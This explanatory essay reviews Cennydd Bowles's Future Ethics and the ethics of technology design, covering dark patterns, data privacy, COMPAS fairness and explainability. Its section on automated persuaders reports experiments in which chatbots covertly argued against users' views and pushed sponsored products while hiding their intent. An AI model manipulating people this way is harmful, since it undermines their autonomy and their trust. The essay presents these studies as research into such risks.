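# Cennydd Bowles's Future Ethics (2018) and the ethics of emerging technology

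## The book, its author and its claim that technology is not neutral

*Future Ethics* (2018) is a book by the British designer Cennydd Bowles about the moral questions that digital technology raises for the people who make it. Bowles wrote it for designers, product managers and software engineers. He introduces them to modern moral philosophy and applies it to emerging technology, whose main social effects are still to come. In 2018, that meant machine vision, autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Bowles bases his practical advice, and most of his case for holding technologists responsible, on the claim that technology is never a neutral tool.

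### From Twitter to a book on ethics

Bowles came to the subject through product design. He worked at the agency Clearleft, and in 2010 he published *Undercover User Experience Design*, a guide to introducing good design practice in organisations with little money or appetite for it. In 2012 he joined Twitter, where he managed design at its UK office. In an interview for All Tech Is Human's *Changemakers*, he recalled an industry that still credited itself with the Arab Spring and assumed that its products would free people from old hierarchies. Gamergate, a trolling campaign of 2014 and 2015 against women in the gaming industry, ran largely on Twitter and changed his mind. He concluded that the company and the industry were "failing in our responsibilities toward vulnerable users", and he left Twitter in 2015.

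He gave a more specific example to the journalist Jeff Link, who interviewed him in *Ethical UX Design Fosters Inclusivity* (2020). Bowles said that Twitter had no block function for about a year, although early female users were already reporting harassment. He said the company defended this by citing free speech and asking "who are we to arbitrate?" He suspected that a mostly male staff did not know what harassment felt like. His account was based on what he had read, as these events happened well before he worked there.

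After leaving Twitter, Bowles began writing the book. A conference profile, IxDA's *Cennydd Bowles*, gave its planned title as *Ethical by Design* and its due date as 2017. Lloyd, a friend who read early drafts, writes in *Future Ethics by Cennydd Bowles* that the book took two years. NowNext Press published it in September 2018 at 230 pages. Alan Cooper, who wrote *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, contributed the foreword, and Lydia Nicholas, Thomas Wendt and Damien Williams were the technical reviewers.

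The 2018 author biography describes Bowles as a "designer and writer" whose focus is ethics, but does not call him an ethicist. Two years later he told Link he was cautious about the title because he thought it should go to people with doctorates in philosophy. He said designers who have read enough could translate the philosophers' work for their colleagues. But his website later described him as a technology ethicist, when he was studying practical ethics at Oxford.

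### The nine chapters

Bowles's contents list for *Future Ethics* runs as follows.

1. *Trouble in Paradise*: whether technology is neutral, and what stops companies from acting ethically.
2. *Do No Harm?*: unintended consequences, externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction), algorithmic bias, and ways to imagine harm in advance.
3. *Persuasive Mechanisms*: dark patterns (interfaces that push users into choices at their own expense), addiction, political persuasion. Introduces deontology.
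4. *The Data Deluge*: privacy, re-identification, fairer data exchanges. Introduces utilitarianism.
5. *Seeing Through New Eyes*: computer vision, listening machines, explainable algorithms. Introduces virtue ethics.
6. *You Have Twenty Seconds To Comply*: moderation, encryption, surveillance, autonomous war, and when to disobey.
7. *Software Is Heating The World*: energy use, scarcity and the climate.
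8. *No Cash, No Jobs, No Hope?*: work, inequality, the moral status of machines, superintelligence.
9. *A New Tech Philosophy*: leadership, the business case for ethics, and whether companies need specialists.

The sequence starts with harms that any reader in 2018 would have met, such as a manipulative sign-up form or a leaked database, and moves towards larger and more distant ones. The progression is loose, since climate change, which the seventh chapter covers, was not a distant prospect.

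Bowles introduces moral theories alongside practical problems rather than all at the start. He introduces deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, with persuasion, where the obvious worry is whether a company is using people. Utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the greatest total well-being, comes with data, because firms justify collecting it by the benefits. Virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, comes with machines that watch and listen. In a section of the data chapter called "Utilitarianism or deontology?", Bowles makes clear that more than one theory can apply to the same kind of problem. He has introduced all three by the end of chapter five, so he can draw on any of them when he discusses war and work.

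### Tools, forces and a third position

The first chapter's argument begins with two familiar views. Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a neutral tool and only its users can be praised or blamed. Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change whatever people intend. These theories are opposites, but they work equally well as excuses. An instrumentalist manufacturer can blame the customer who misused the product, and a determinist one can say that the change was coming anyway. Systems Souls Society's *Finding Virtue in the Virtual* (2021) likewise treats the two as related errors, because both hide how responsibility is spread across the people who design, regulate, use and profit from a technology.

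Bowles observes that the technology industry uses both determinism and instrumentalism. In her UXPA Magazine review, *How to Build A Better Future (Book Review)*, Audrey Bryson explains that technologists describe their goals in determinist language and retreat to instrumentalism when things go wrong. She quotes Bowles's version of the creed: "technology will change the world, but if the world changes, don't blame us." His memories of Twitter fit this pattern. The company credited technology with winning the Arab Spring, but called itself only a channel for other people's speech when women reported harassment.

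Showing that someone's beliefs are inconsistent does not show which one is false, though. An instrumentalist could drop the grand promises and still hold that technology is neutral. Bowles therefore needs a positive account of how people and technologies relate, and he takes it from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. According to Verbeek's mediation theory, people and technologies shape each other and act together; in Bowles's words, "humans and technologies co-create the world." The theory is part of a wider shift in the philosophy of technology. Older philosophers wrote about technology in general and its alienating effects, while their successors, as Davis explains in *Philosophy of Technology ‘Un-Disciplined’* (2016), study how specific technologies mediate particular human experiences.

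Bowles uses the gun to illustrate this claim. In a conference talk a few months after publication, *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles at SustainableUX* (2019), he granted some truth to the saying that guns don't kill people, people do, but said that a gunman "sure as hell can". The person with the weapon is a hybrid actor, able to do things that neither could do alone.

An instrumentalist will answer, correctly, that a court still tries the man and not the gun. Bowles can accept this. He needs only the people who designed and sold the gun to share responsibility for what it makes possible, and the hybrid picture allows for this.

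This view also creates a difficulty, because when many contributors share an action, each can disown it. Bowles told All Tech Is Human that modern products depend on so many layers of hardware, platforms and libraries that it can be hard to say who is responsible for an outcome. His rule is that the company closest to the user answers for the whole service, including how its partners handle data. The rule is a practical decision about who should bear the burden, and it does not follow from mediation theory. He defends it partly on the ground that the industry is powerful and well paid.

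### Design as applied ethics

If technologies help to shape what people do, then designing them is moral work, even when nobody discusses ethics. Bowles's slogan for this idea is that design is the application of ethics. Hidde, who reported on one of Bowles's Amsterdam talks in *Calm tech, platform abuse and reality*, notes that the book explains the idea in detail.

The 2019 talk gives a short version of the argument. Designing something means making a claim about how people should interact with it. Because people also deal with each other, with governments and with the planet through their tools, it also means making a claim about how they should live together. Choosing one design discards thousands of alternative futures. All of this involves deciding what should happen, so design involves ethical choices whether or not the designer notices. His plainest example is razor wire. Its designer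 has decided that a person's right to private property matters enough to justify injuring someone who violates it.

"Applied ethics" usually means careful reasoning from principles to cases, which a razor-wire designer may not have done. Bowles uses the phrase more loosely, to mean that designers apply values whether or not they have examined them, and he complains that technologists mostly haven't. The slogan is no help in deciding whose values should win when a designer, a manager and the public disagree. That requires the moral theories, and sometimes politics.

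### Robert Moses's bridges

In the same talk, Bowles used the best-known example in the field to argue that even inert objects carry politics. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. Winner argued that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s on, had them built low to discourage buses and the poor and Black residents who depended on them. Bowles retold the story in stronger terms, calling Moses a racist who "racially segregated the entire New York City area" through structures like these, and saying that the buses could not get to the beaches. He reasoned that if a bridge can do this, software can too.

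The history is much shakier than his telling of it. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges traced the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found that Winner had taken it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, where the claim about intent rests on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with a regional planner, Lee Koppelman, who had noticed how low the bridges were and drawn his own conclusion decades after their construction. Joerges then raised several objections:

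- American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks by rule, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even with higher bridges.
- A railway and a dense network of ordinary roads already served Long Island.
- Raising the bridges would have cost a great deal.

Joerges still called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a structural racist. In a 2021 Washington Post investigation, excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, Columbia University historian Kenneth Jackson wrote that "Caro is wrong" and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had attributed their height to cost.

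Newer evidence supports the story. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted it, as he explains in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, on the history site Bunk. He compared the clearances of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth.

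Caro also answers the objection that buses were banned anyway. In an interview excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, he recalled Shapiro telling him that legislation can always be changed, but "It's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up." On that account, the bridges would keep buses out even if a later law allowed them. This explains well why someone would build a barrier that the rules had made redundant, but it comes from the same witness as the original claim. Campanella's measurements show that the bridges were unusually low, but not why. Moses's bigotry is well attested, but a racist purpose behind these bridges is plausible but unproven. The beaches were also never sealed off, since by Shapiro's own account buses could still take local roads, though these were long and discouraging.

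The story also changes as people repeat it, which Joerges compared to a game of Chinese whispers. Even Winner, in his preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* (2020), places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built alongside the parkways to relieve congestion. He adds that "whatever one thinks" of the bridges, they can prompt a search for other political artefacts, and that the general point is by now fairly obvious.

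Joerges did not grant Winner even that. Replying to critics in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), he said he had never aimed to prove Winner's history wrong. He found Winner's thesis "doubtful for any technical artefact, not only for Moses' low bridges." In his view, the power of a thing lies in the rules and rights that determine who owns it, who may use it and who gets to decide, rather than in its shape.

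The evidence from Long Island partly supports him. Taller bridges would have changed little there, because the parkway rules kept buses out, Moses vetoed a rail branch to Jones Beach, and, according to Caro, Black groups found it very hard to get the permits that chartered buses needed.

Bowles's claim still holds, but in a more modest form than the bridges suggest. He has better examples, including one in the same talk. A newspaper graphic showed deaths in the Iraq conflict as dripping blood. A second designer reversed the message using the same data, by flipping the chart, changing red to blue and writing a headline about declining deaths. The design's effect is clear here without guessing at anyone's secret motives.

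Twitter's missing block button is an even better example, because in software the policy and the design are often the same lines of code. Joerges could reply that the real cause was a policy, the company's attachment to free speech, and he would be partly right. But a user who cannot block a harasser faces both the policy and the design at once, so the two are much harder to separate than a traffic regulation and a concrete overpass.

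Bowles has to give up Moses as proof that a designer can build a political intention into an object and count on the result. He never needed that proof, because the harms that worry him come mostly from negligence, and his standard for negligence is that "unintended does not mean unforeseeable." A story about a man who plotted to keep people off a beach illustrates that standard poorly because it is about intended harm.

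### Three aims

When Link asked him in 2020 what he had hoped to communicate, Bowles said technologists should stop behaving as though they were "the first group of people on these shores" and should listen to academics and learn from the millennia of work ethicists have done. He also said they should consider everyone their work affects, including people who don't use it. For example, Facebook may hold a shadow profile of someone who never joined, assembled from other people's photographs and from tracking across the web. Bowles thinks designers have a moral duty to anticipate and reduce such harms, much as the law holds tobacco firms liable for passive smoking.

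His last aim was to look further ahead. Product teams plan for the next six months or the next earnings call, but the consequences of their work may take ten years to appear. He softened the line about foreseeability by conceding that nobody could have expected Mark Zuckerberg in 2004 to anticipate foreign states using Facebook to interfere in American democracy. He faulted the companies for still not taking the problems seriously enough after they had grown. A designer who accepts this has to keep checking for harm long after launch.

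## Moral theories as tests for persuasive design and personal data

To check a design for harm, a team needs some standard to check it against. In his 2019 conference talk, Bowles condensed the book's three moral theories into four questions to ask before shipping. Bowles's slides from the same year word them like this:

1. What if everyone did what I'm about to do? (deontology)
2. Am I treating people as ends or means? (deontology)
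3. Am I maximising happiness for the greatest number? (utilitarianism)
4. Would I be happy for this to be a front-page story? (virtue ethics)

Bowles chose an ordinary example, in which a product manager wants a subscription to renew automatically unless the customer switches renewal off. He applied only the first question to this case. The other three verdicts below extend his example, and he might not agree with them.

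### Two questions from Kant

The first two questions come from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Bowles reasons that if every company shipped every deceptive interface it could think of, people would trust their devices far less and technology would get worse, so a designer has grounds to refuse to make one.

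Bowles's argument differs slightly from Kant's. Bowles asks whether the world would be better or worse if everyone acted the same way, which is a question about consequences, whereas Kant asked whether a principle could still work once everyone followed it. A false promise to repay a loan succeeds only because most such promises are honest. A sneaky default works similarly, because it relies on people assuming that defaults are safe to leave alone. If every default were deceptive, users would check them all and the trick would stop working.

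The usual objection is that the answer depends on how someone describes the act. The same default fails the test when described as "profiting from customers who forget" but passes when described as "keeping the service running so that nobody loses access". Bowles gets a clear answer because he adds the condition "if we believe that this is an intentionally deceptive solution", which the product manager would dispute. A Kantian can reply that the right description includes the manager's real reason. A good question to ask in a meeting is whether the manager would still want this default if every customer remembered the renewal date. If the honest answer is no, the plan depends on customers forgetting.

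Kant's second principle forbids treating people *merely* as means. Bowles's short version drops "merely", which matters because every shop uses its customers as a means to revenue. The test is whether customers could knowingly agree to the arrangement. Automatic renewal passes if the company states the terms clearly, sends a reminder and makes cancelling easy, but fails if the income depends on people not noticing. Bowles was thinking of large data-driven companies, where users gradually become experimental subjects and a way to hit targets. In a later statement to a regulators' workshop, *Thoughts on harmful design*, he blamed metrics-driven product management for this and largely excused designers, his own profession.

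### Adding up happiness

Only the third question lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose a service has 100,000 subscribers. Automatic renewal saves 95,000 of them some bother, which gives each one unit of well-being. The other 5,000 had forgotten about it and lose 15 units each when a charge they can't afford arrives. The gains come to 95,000 and the losses to 75,000, so automatic renewal passes the test with a net gain of 20,000, even though it badly hurts one subscriber in twenty. Bowles raised this problem himself, calling it the "tyranny of the majority", and gave the grimmer example of a 99% majority that wants to exile or execute the remaining 1%. He also doubted that anyone could do such sums for every decision.

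Another difficulty with his wording is that the choice that produces the greatest happiness may not benefit the greatest number. If the unlucky customers each lose 20 units instead of 15, the total falls to −5,000, even though 95% of subscribers still gain.

Utilitarians have a decent reply to the first sum. Utilitarianism requires choosing the best available option, and a positive total doesn't show that a design is the best one. Suppose a reminder email annoys each of the 100,000 subscribers by a tenth of a unit but lets 4,000 of the forgetful ones cancel in time. The total is now 95,000 − 10,000 − 15,000, or +70,000, which is higher than the total for silent renewal, so a utilitarian should reject silent renewal. The reply doesn't help where no better option exists, and even with the reminder, 1,000 people still lose out for everyone else's convenience.

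For the design stage, Bowles adds John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing rules without knowing which position in the system one will hold. His example is a welfare programme that should seem fair to someone who might turn out to be a taxpayer, a claimant or an administrator. A designer who applies this test to the subscription has to imagine being one of the 5,000.

The veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter, though. Someone who maximises expected gain would accept the silent default, because a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 15 give an expected gain of 0.2. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with reasoning of this kind. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would guard against the worst position, which favours leaving renewal off, since a customer who forgets then loses only access. But he was writing about the basic institutions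 of a society, where such caution is easier to justify than for a streaming service.

Bowles has since said that utilitarianism is the theory he likes least. In *American impressions*, about the course he taught in 2024 at Elon University in North Carolina, he writes that he struggled to teach it because "I disagree with its primary assumptions". When he polls his audiences, they tend to disapprove of utilitarian ideas. He takes this as a sign that his bias shows, and says he'll work on it. The bias matters for his method because teams that learn the third question from him may not learn its uses as well as its faults.

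### The front page, and what to do when the tests disagree

Bowles turns the virtue ethicist's concern with character into a question about accountability: would I sign my name to the decision? For automatic renewal, the answer again depends on the details. A news story that a company renews subscriptions would embarrass nobody, but it would probably be embarrassing if the story said the company had charged people for years after they last logged in.

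Bowles concedes that fear of embarrassment is a shaky basis for moral action. He gives a better account of the test in a later blog post on the business case for ethics, where he calls it the Sunlight Test and connects it to integrity. He suggests that people who decide one way at work and another at home have compromised their wholeness as a person. This largely answers the worry about motive, since someone with integrity would mind the mismatch even if it were never reported. The test still relies on what readers find shocking, and they may have grown used to a bad practice.

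The theories can also give different answers to the same question. Bowles offered his friend Lloyd a free copy of the book, either as a digital file or as a paperback printed and shipped by Amazon, which Lloyd boycotts. Thinking as a utilitarian, Lloyd leaned towards the paperback, because he was more likely to read it and the environmental difference was probably negligible. As a deontologist, he asked what would happen if everyone ordered through Amazon, and chose the digital copy. As a virtue ethicist, he noticed he was willing to tell people he had taken the paperback, and decided this made it the right choice.

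Bowles gives no rule for ranking the tests. He ends the talk by inviting listeners to ask which one makes most sense to them, which lets them pick whichever gives the convenient answer. The tests are safer as prompts in a design critique, where colleagues can object. They agree fairly well on automatic renewal, since all four support clear terms, a reminder and an easy exit.

### Dark patterns

A switch that is already on is a type of dark pattern called preselection. The British researcher Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010. *Over the Edge 2.0* (Brignull and Bowles, 2026) lists 16 kinds, including false countdowns, hidden costs and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Brignull and Bowles now call them "harmful patterns" because the older term may carry racial connotations.

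They argue that such patterns are wrong even when nobody can show harm, because each one deceives, coerces or manipulates. Deception gives the user a false belief. Coercion removes a reasonable option and leaves the user worse off. Manipulation bypasses the user's reasoning, or makes refusal so tiresome that the user gives in. This argument is closer to Kant's ethics than to utilitarianism. The definitions are also broad. Deception includes accidental misinformation, so a sentence that misleads only because it is badly worded can qualify.

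The techniques almost certainly work. Brignull and Bowles cite an experiment by Chile's consumer agency in which changing the default in a cookie banner cut the share of people rejecting cookies from 67.2% to 5.5%. At the ticket marketplace StubHub, users who saw the fees only at the end spent about 21% more than those who saw the full price at the start.

Bowles and Brignull first applied this analysis to a large company in January 2024, in a study of how Microsoft steers Windows users towards its Edge browser. They found that Microsoft repeatedly used harmful patterns. Bowles writes in *Major new work* that the one that bothered him most was a message that Edge inserted into Google's Chrome download page. Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, commissioned the study. In *Over the Edge*, its summary of the findings, Mozilla complains that Firefox depends on operating systems supplied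 by competing browser makers. Bowles says that he and Brignull had full control of the report, but Mozilla's interest still affected which company was studied, and they did not examine Microsoft's competitors.

For the 2026 follow-up, Brignull and Bowles ran Windows 10 and 11 on eight virtual machines set to the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany, and put their screenshots online. They concluded that users in all four regions still could not install, set or keep another browser without harmful interference. Germany had fewer of the patterns, and the message on the Chrome page did not appear there. They credit European regulation for this and interpret the difference between regions as minimal compliance.

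The study is good evidence of what appeared on the screens but weaker evidence of how the designs affected users, because it relied on two experts' judgments and didn't measure users' responses. The authors suspect that the patterns helped Edge grow, but their own figures hardly support this. Between early 2024 and early 2026, Edge's share of Windows browsing rose by 6.6 percentage points in Germany and by only 4.3 in the United States. The German figure partly predates Microsoft's European changes, which the company was still announcing in June 2025.

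The US Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile pursued a case much like Bowles's example. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime membership without proper consent and made cancelling needlessly hard. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Prime still renews automatically. The commission's complaint concerned enrolment and cancellation, which is also where the four tests find fault.

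### Automated persuaders

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for a system that, unlike a default setting, adapts to each person. It uses data about them to decide what to show them, records their response and adjusts continually. In 2018 Bowles worried that this sort of automation could manipulate people in ways they would be unable to resist.

Part of that worry has come true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the opinion experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The chatbots moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could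 win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, chatbots raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

But only 48% of the people who began opposed to a proposal supported it after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The chatbots' advantage came mainly from supplying many more claims, in replies that averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, and had little to do with hidden psychological techniques. The chatbots did no better than coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and length.

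Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, while manipulation uses deception to get around that process. By this test, information-heavy chatbots seem acceptable. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally persuasive. Being able to inspect a chatbot's reasons offers people limited protection if they can barely tell whether those reasons are accurate.

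*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the covert influence Bowles feared. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation by 21. This is strong evidence against the idea that slow, hidden pressure is especially powerful. But the experiment doesn't fully test the hypernudge, because the chatbot waited for the topic to arise, while a company with something to sell could raise it itself.

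Persuasion in shopping looks more worrying. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose products with a chatbot's help and marked one product in five as sponsored, so random choice would produce a sponsored purchase about 20% of the time. When the chatbot merely listed the sponsored products first, the figure was 26.8%. When it promoted them, more than half of participants chose one, even with a label and a warning. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent lowered the figure to 40.7%, so here too concealment made it less effective.

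The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is still no sign of these effects outside studies. Overall, the evidence supports Bowles's concern about automated persuasion, particularly in commerce, but does not support calling it "irresistible".

### Personal data and the limits of anonymity

A system that adapts to individuals needs data about them, and companies usually promise to anonymise what they collect. Bowles warned in 2019 that anonymised data always carries some risk of re-identification, because someone may later combine it with other data or apply a better algorithm. His later essay *Artificial intelligence* gives two examples. Two researchers identified Netflix users by matching Netflix records with data from the film site IMDb, then deduced the users' political leanings. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon found that she could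 identify more than half of the US population from gender, date of birth and town.

A rough calculation shows why so few facts can identify someone. Two genders and 80 years of birth dates make about 58,400 combinations. In a town of 20,000 people spread evenly over them, roughly 70% would have a unique combination. Anyone with another list that gives names alongside town, gender and birth date can put a name to most of the records.

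This is a problem for more than one of the tests. A utilitarian can't quantify a harm that depends on what other people will publish in ten years, and a user can't give fully informed consent to it. But a harm can be possible without being likely. Medical research relies on such records, and refusing to share any data that somebody might one day re-identify would also do serious harm.

Bowles also separates advertising from tracking. A company can show an advert beside an article about bicycles without knowing who is reading it, so people can object to surveillance without objecting to free, ad-funded services. Bowles and Brignull wrote in 2026 that trading personal data for something valuable is acceptable if the exchange is transparent and consensual. The distinction between advertising and tracking is sound, but it may be harder to act on. Companies track people because they expect targeted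 adverts to earn more, so a service that gives up tracking may have to charge, show more adverts or accept a lower income.

### Making data visible, and making people stop

Bowles first proposes making such exchanges fairer by showing people where their data goes. His model is the Toyota Prius's energy display, which lets drivers see how their braking and acceleration affect the flow of power, and so learn to use less. He imagines a free home hub, funded by adverts, that similarly displays what data it collects and what it passes to advertisers. A user who objected to sharing biometric data could immediately remove it from the exchange.

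The comparison with the car has limits. A driver sees the result of an action within seconds and pays for the fuel, whereas the effects of sharing data may come years later, through companies that the display doesn't cover. The firm that profits from the data would also design the display. Brignull and Bowles, both experts, studied Edge's synchronisation screens closely and were "still less than certain" what data the browser sent where. Their uncertainty shows that a clear display would be useful, and that a company might be far from providing one.

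Evidence on disclosure is mixed. In the shopping experiment, the label and the advance warning reduced sponsored choices only slightly, to 55.5%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in political conversations on 60 British policy issues, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on every issue, while a simple label did little. A display that explained what a company wanted from the data might therefore do more good than one that only showed the data moving.

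His second proposal is to slow people down. Designers usually try to remove effort, following the usability writer Steve Krug's motto "don't make me think". Bowles would sometimes add effort instead. Before the home hub collected sensitive data, it would explain the risk of re-identification and make the user write "I agree" with a finger or a stylus.

Writing two words shows that people made an effort, but not that they understood what they agreed to, and Bowles offered no evidence that it improves comprehension. People would probably learn to write the words without thinking, as they click through cookie banners. The task would also be hardest for those with poor literacy or limited use of their hands. Friction can also be used to manipulate people, and Brignull and Bowles's list includes needless effort as the pattern called obstruction. Bowles's proposal differs because it puts the effort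 before the choice that benefits the company, so refusing and withdrawing would have to stay easy.

In Chile's cookie experiment, a single default changed many people's answers. This suggests that leaving collection off until someone asks for it would be simpler than any formal consent process and may protect more people. Companies would lose a great deal of data, and some users would miss out on features they'd have liked. Bowles seems to regard the question of consent as open. One of the essays he set at Elon asked whether the consent that billions of people give to technology companies is valid, given how complex the technology has become.

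## Algorithmic bias, automation and advanced AI

Organisations also use personal data to predict what people will do, and act on the predictions. The second chapter of *Future Ethics* covers the main danger, algorithmic bias, in which a system's outputs are systematically unfair to some groups. Bowles explained its usual cause in his 2023 essay *Artificial intelligence*: "Data always describes the past, and the past is biased."

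Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people with previous convictions, and 400 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 300 of its 400 reoffenders, but only 200 in the second. Arrest records show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, so a system trained on them will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier. Testing the system's predictions against arrest records won't expose the mistake, because the two will match.

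Bowles gives two real cases where it is fairly clear how the bias arose. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down candidates from all-women's colleges, because it had learned from Amazon's own records and the company had overlooked women for technical jobs. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, found that facial recognition systems trained mostly on white faces did not recognise hers until she put on a white mask.

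### COMPAS and its two kinds of error

His best-known example, COMPAS, is harder to interpret. It is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, defendants answered a questionnaire when the jail booked them, and the software gave each a score from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

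In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: share of those *not* arrested again who had scored above 4 | 44.9% | 23.5% |
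| False negative rate: share of those arrested again who had scored 4 or below | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision: share of those scoring above 4 who were arrested again | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica focused on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups, which is roughly what the last row shows. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data behind these figures had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates.

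Bowles wrote in 2023 that learning from a racist past was "precisely what happened" with COMPAS, though he added that the findings were contested. ProPublica's figures show that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants, but they cannot establish that it learned to do so from a racist past, because arithmetic alone would produce a similar pattern.

### Why people have to define fairness

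The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relationship between these rates. If p is the share of a group who reoffend (the base rate), PPV is the precision and FNR is the false negative rate, then the false positive rate is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, and because 70% of its flags are correct, it must also flag 150 people who don't reoffend. That is 30% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In the second group, only 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 140 of them, along with 60 of the 800 who don't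 reoffend, or 7.5%.

An engineer could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 180 people in the second group, but this would harm them and help nobody. It would also cut precision in that group to 37%, so a flag would mean something different in each group. The engineer could instead flag fewer people in the first group, and miss more of those who go on to reoffend. The engineer could avoid this choice only if the predictor were perfect or the groups had equal base rates.

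A group's false positive rate can improve while the group is treated worse. If police arrested another 500 low-risk people from the first group, but the tool flagged none of them and none reoffended, the rate would fall from 30% to 15%. The same 150 people would still be wrongly flagged, and 500 more would have been arrested. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) therefore warns against treating the rate as a measure of a group's well-being.

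Bowles reaches the same conclusion without the algebra. Making a system fairer by one definition often makes it less fair by another, so someone has to decide "which biases to erase and which to accept", and he regards that as a human and social decision. The mathematics supports him on the need to choose, but it also complicates an essay question he set his students at Elon, about whether it is ever acceptable to knowingly release a biased algorithm. Where base rates differ, every imperfect algorithm is biased by some definition, so answering "never" would rule out all of them. It would often rule out human judges too, because the same arithmetic applies to their predictions.

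The formula doesn't determine who should choose, or how. Before the book came out, Bowles worried in a podcast interview with CustomerThink that designers who decide what is good for others could become technocrats, and he recommended involving the public in design. Which error is more serious also depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. Chouldechova's analysis concerns cases where a high score leads to a harsher penalty, so an innocent person has good reason to care about false positives. If a high score led to a place on a support programme, a false negative would be the more serious mistake.

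The base rates are also questionable, because ProPublica counted arrests, not crimes. Part of the gap between 51.4% and 39.4% may reflect how police behave, and no definition of fairness that relies on those records can correct for this.

### Decisions that people can contest

Bowles's main safeguard is a rule that no system should make important decisions about jobs, loans or housing if its operators can't explain the result to the person affected. He told Link this in 2020, and told All Tech Is Human the same about hiring and criminal sentences. He argues that people can't contest a decision if they can't see how it was reached. Some engineers object that deep learning is mathematically impenetrable, since inspecting a neural network reveals only long lists of numbers. Bowles replies that if this is true, it is a reason to keep such networks out of these decisions. By 2023 he had softened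 the rule slightly, writing that there was "a fair case to argue" for it.

How much the rule excludes depends on what counts as an explanation. The fifth chapter of *Future Ethics* follows its section on explainable algorithms with one on counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 16. An applicant who earns £28,000 and owes £9,000 scores 28 − 18 = 10, and the bank refuses her. It could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £34,000 or debts of £6,000. She then knows what to work on, and if she actually owes £5,000, she knows the bank has made a mistake.

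The bank can find these answers by changing the inputs until the decision flips, so the method also works on a neural network that nobody understands. This makes Bowles's rule easier to satisfy but also weaker, because the bank chooses which counterfactuals to disclose. If its system also penalised certain postcodes, the advice about income and debt would still be true, but the applicant would never learn that she would have got the loan at a different address. Counterfactuals help people meet a standard or spot a factual error, but they are much less useful for challenging the standard itself.

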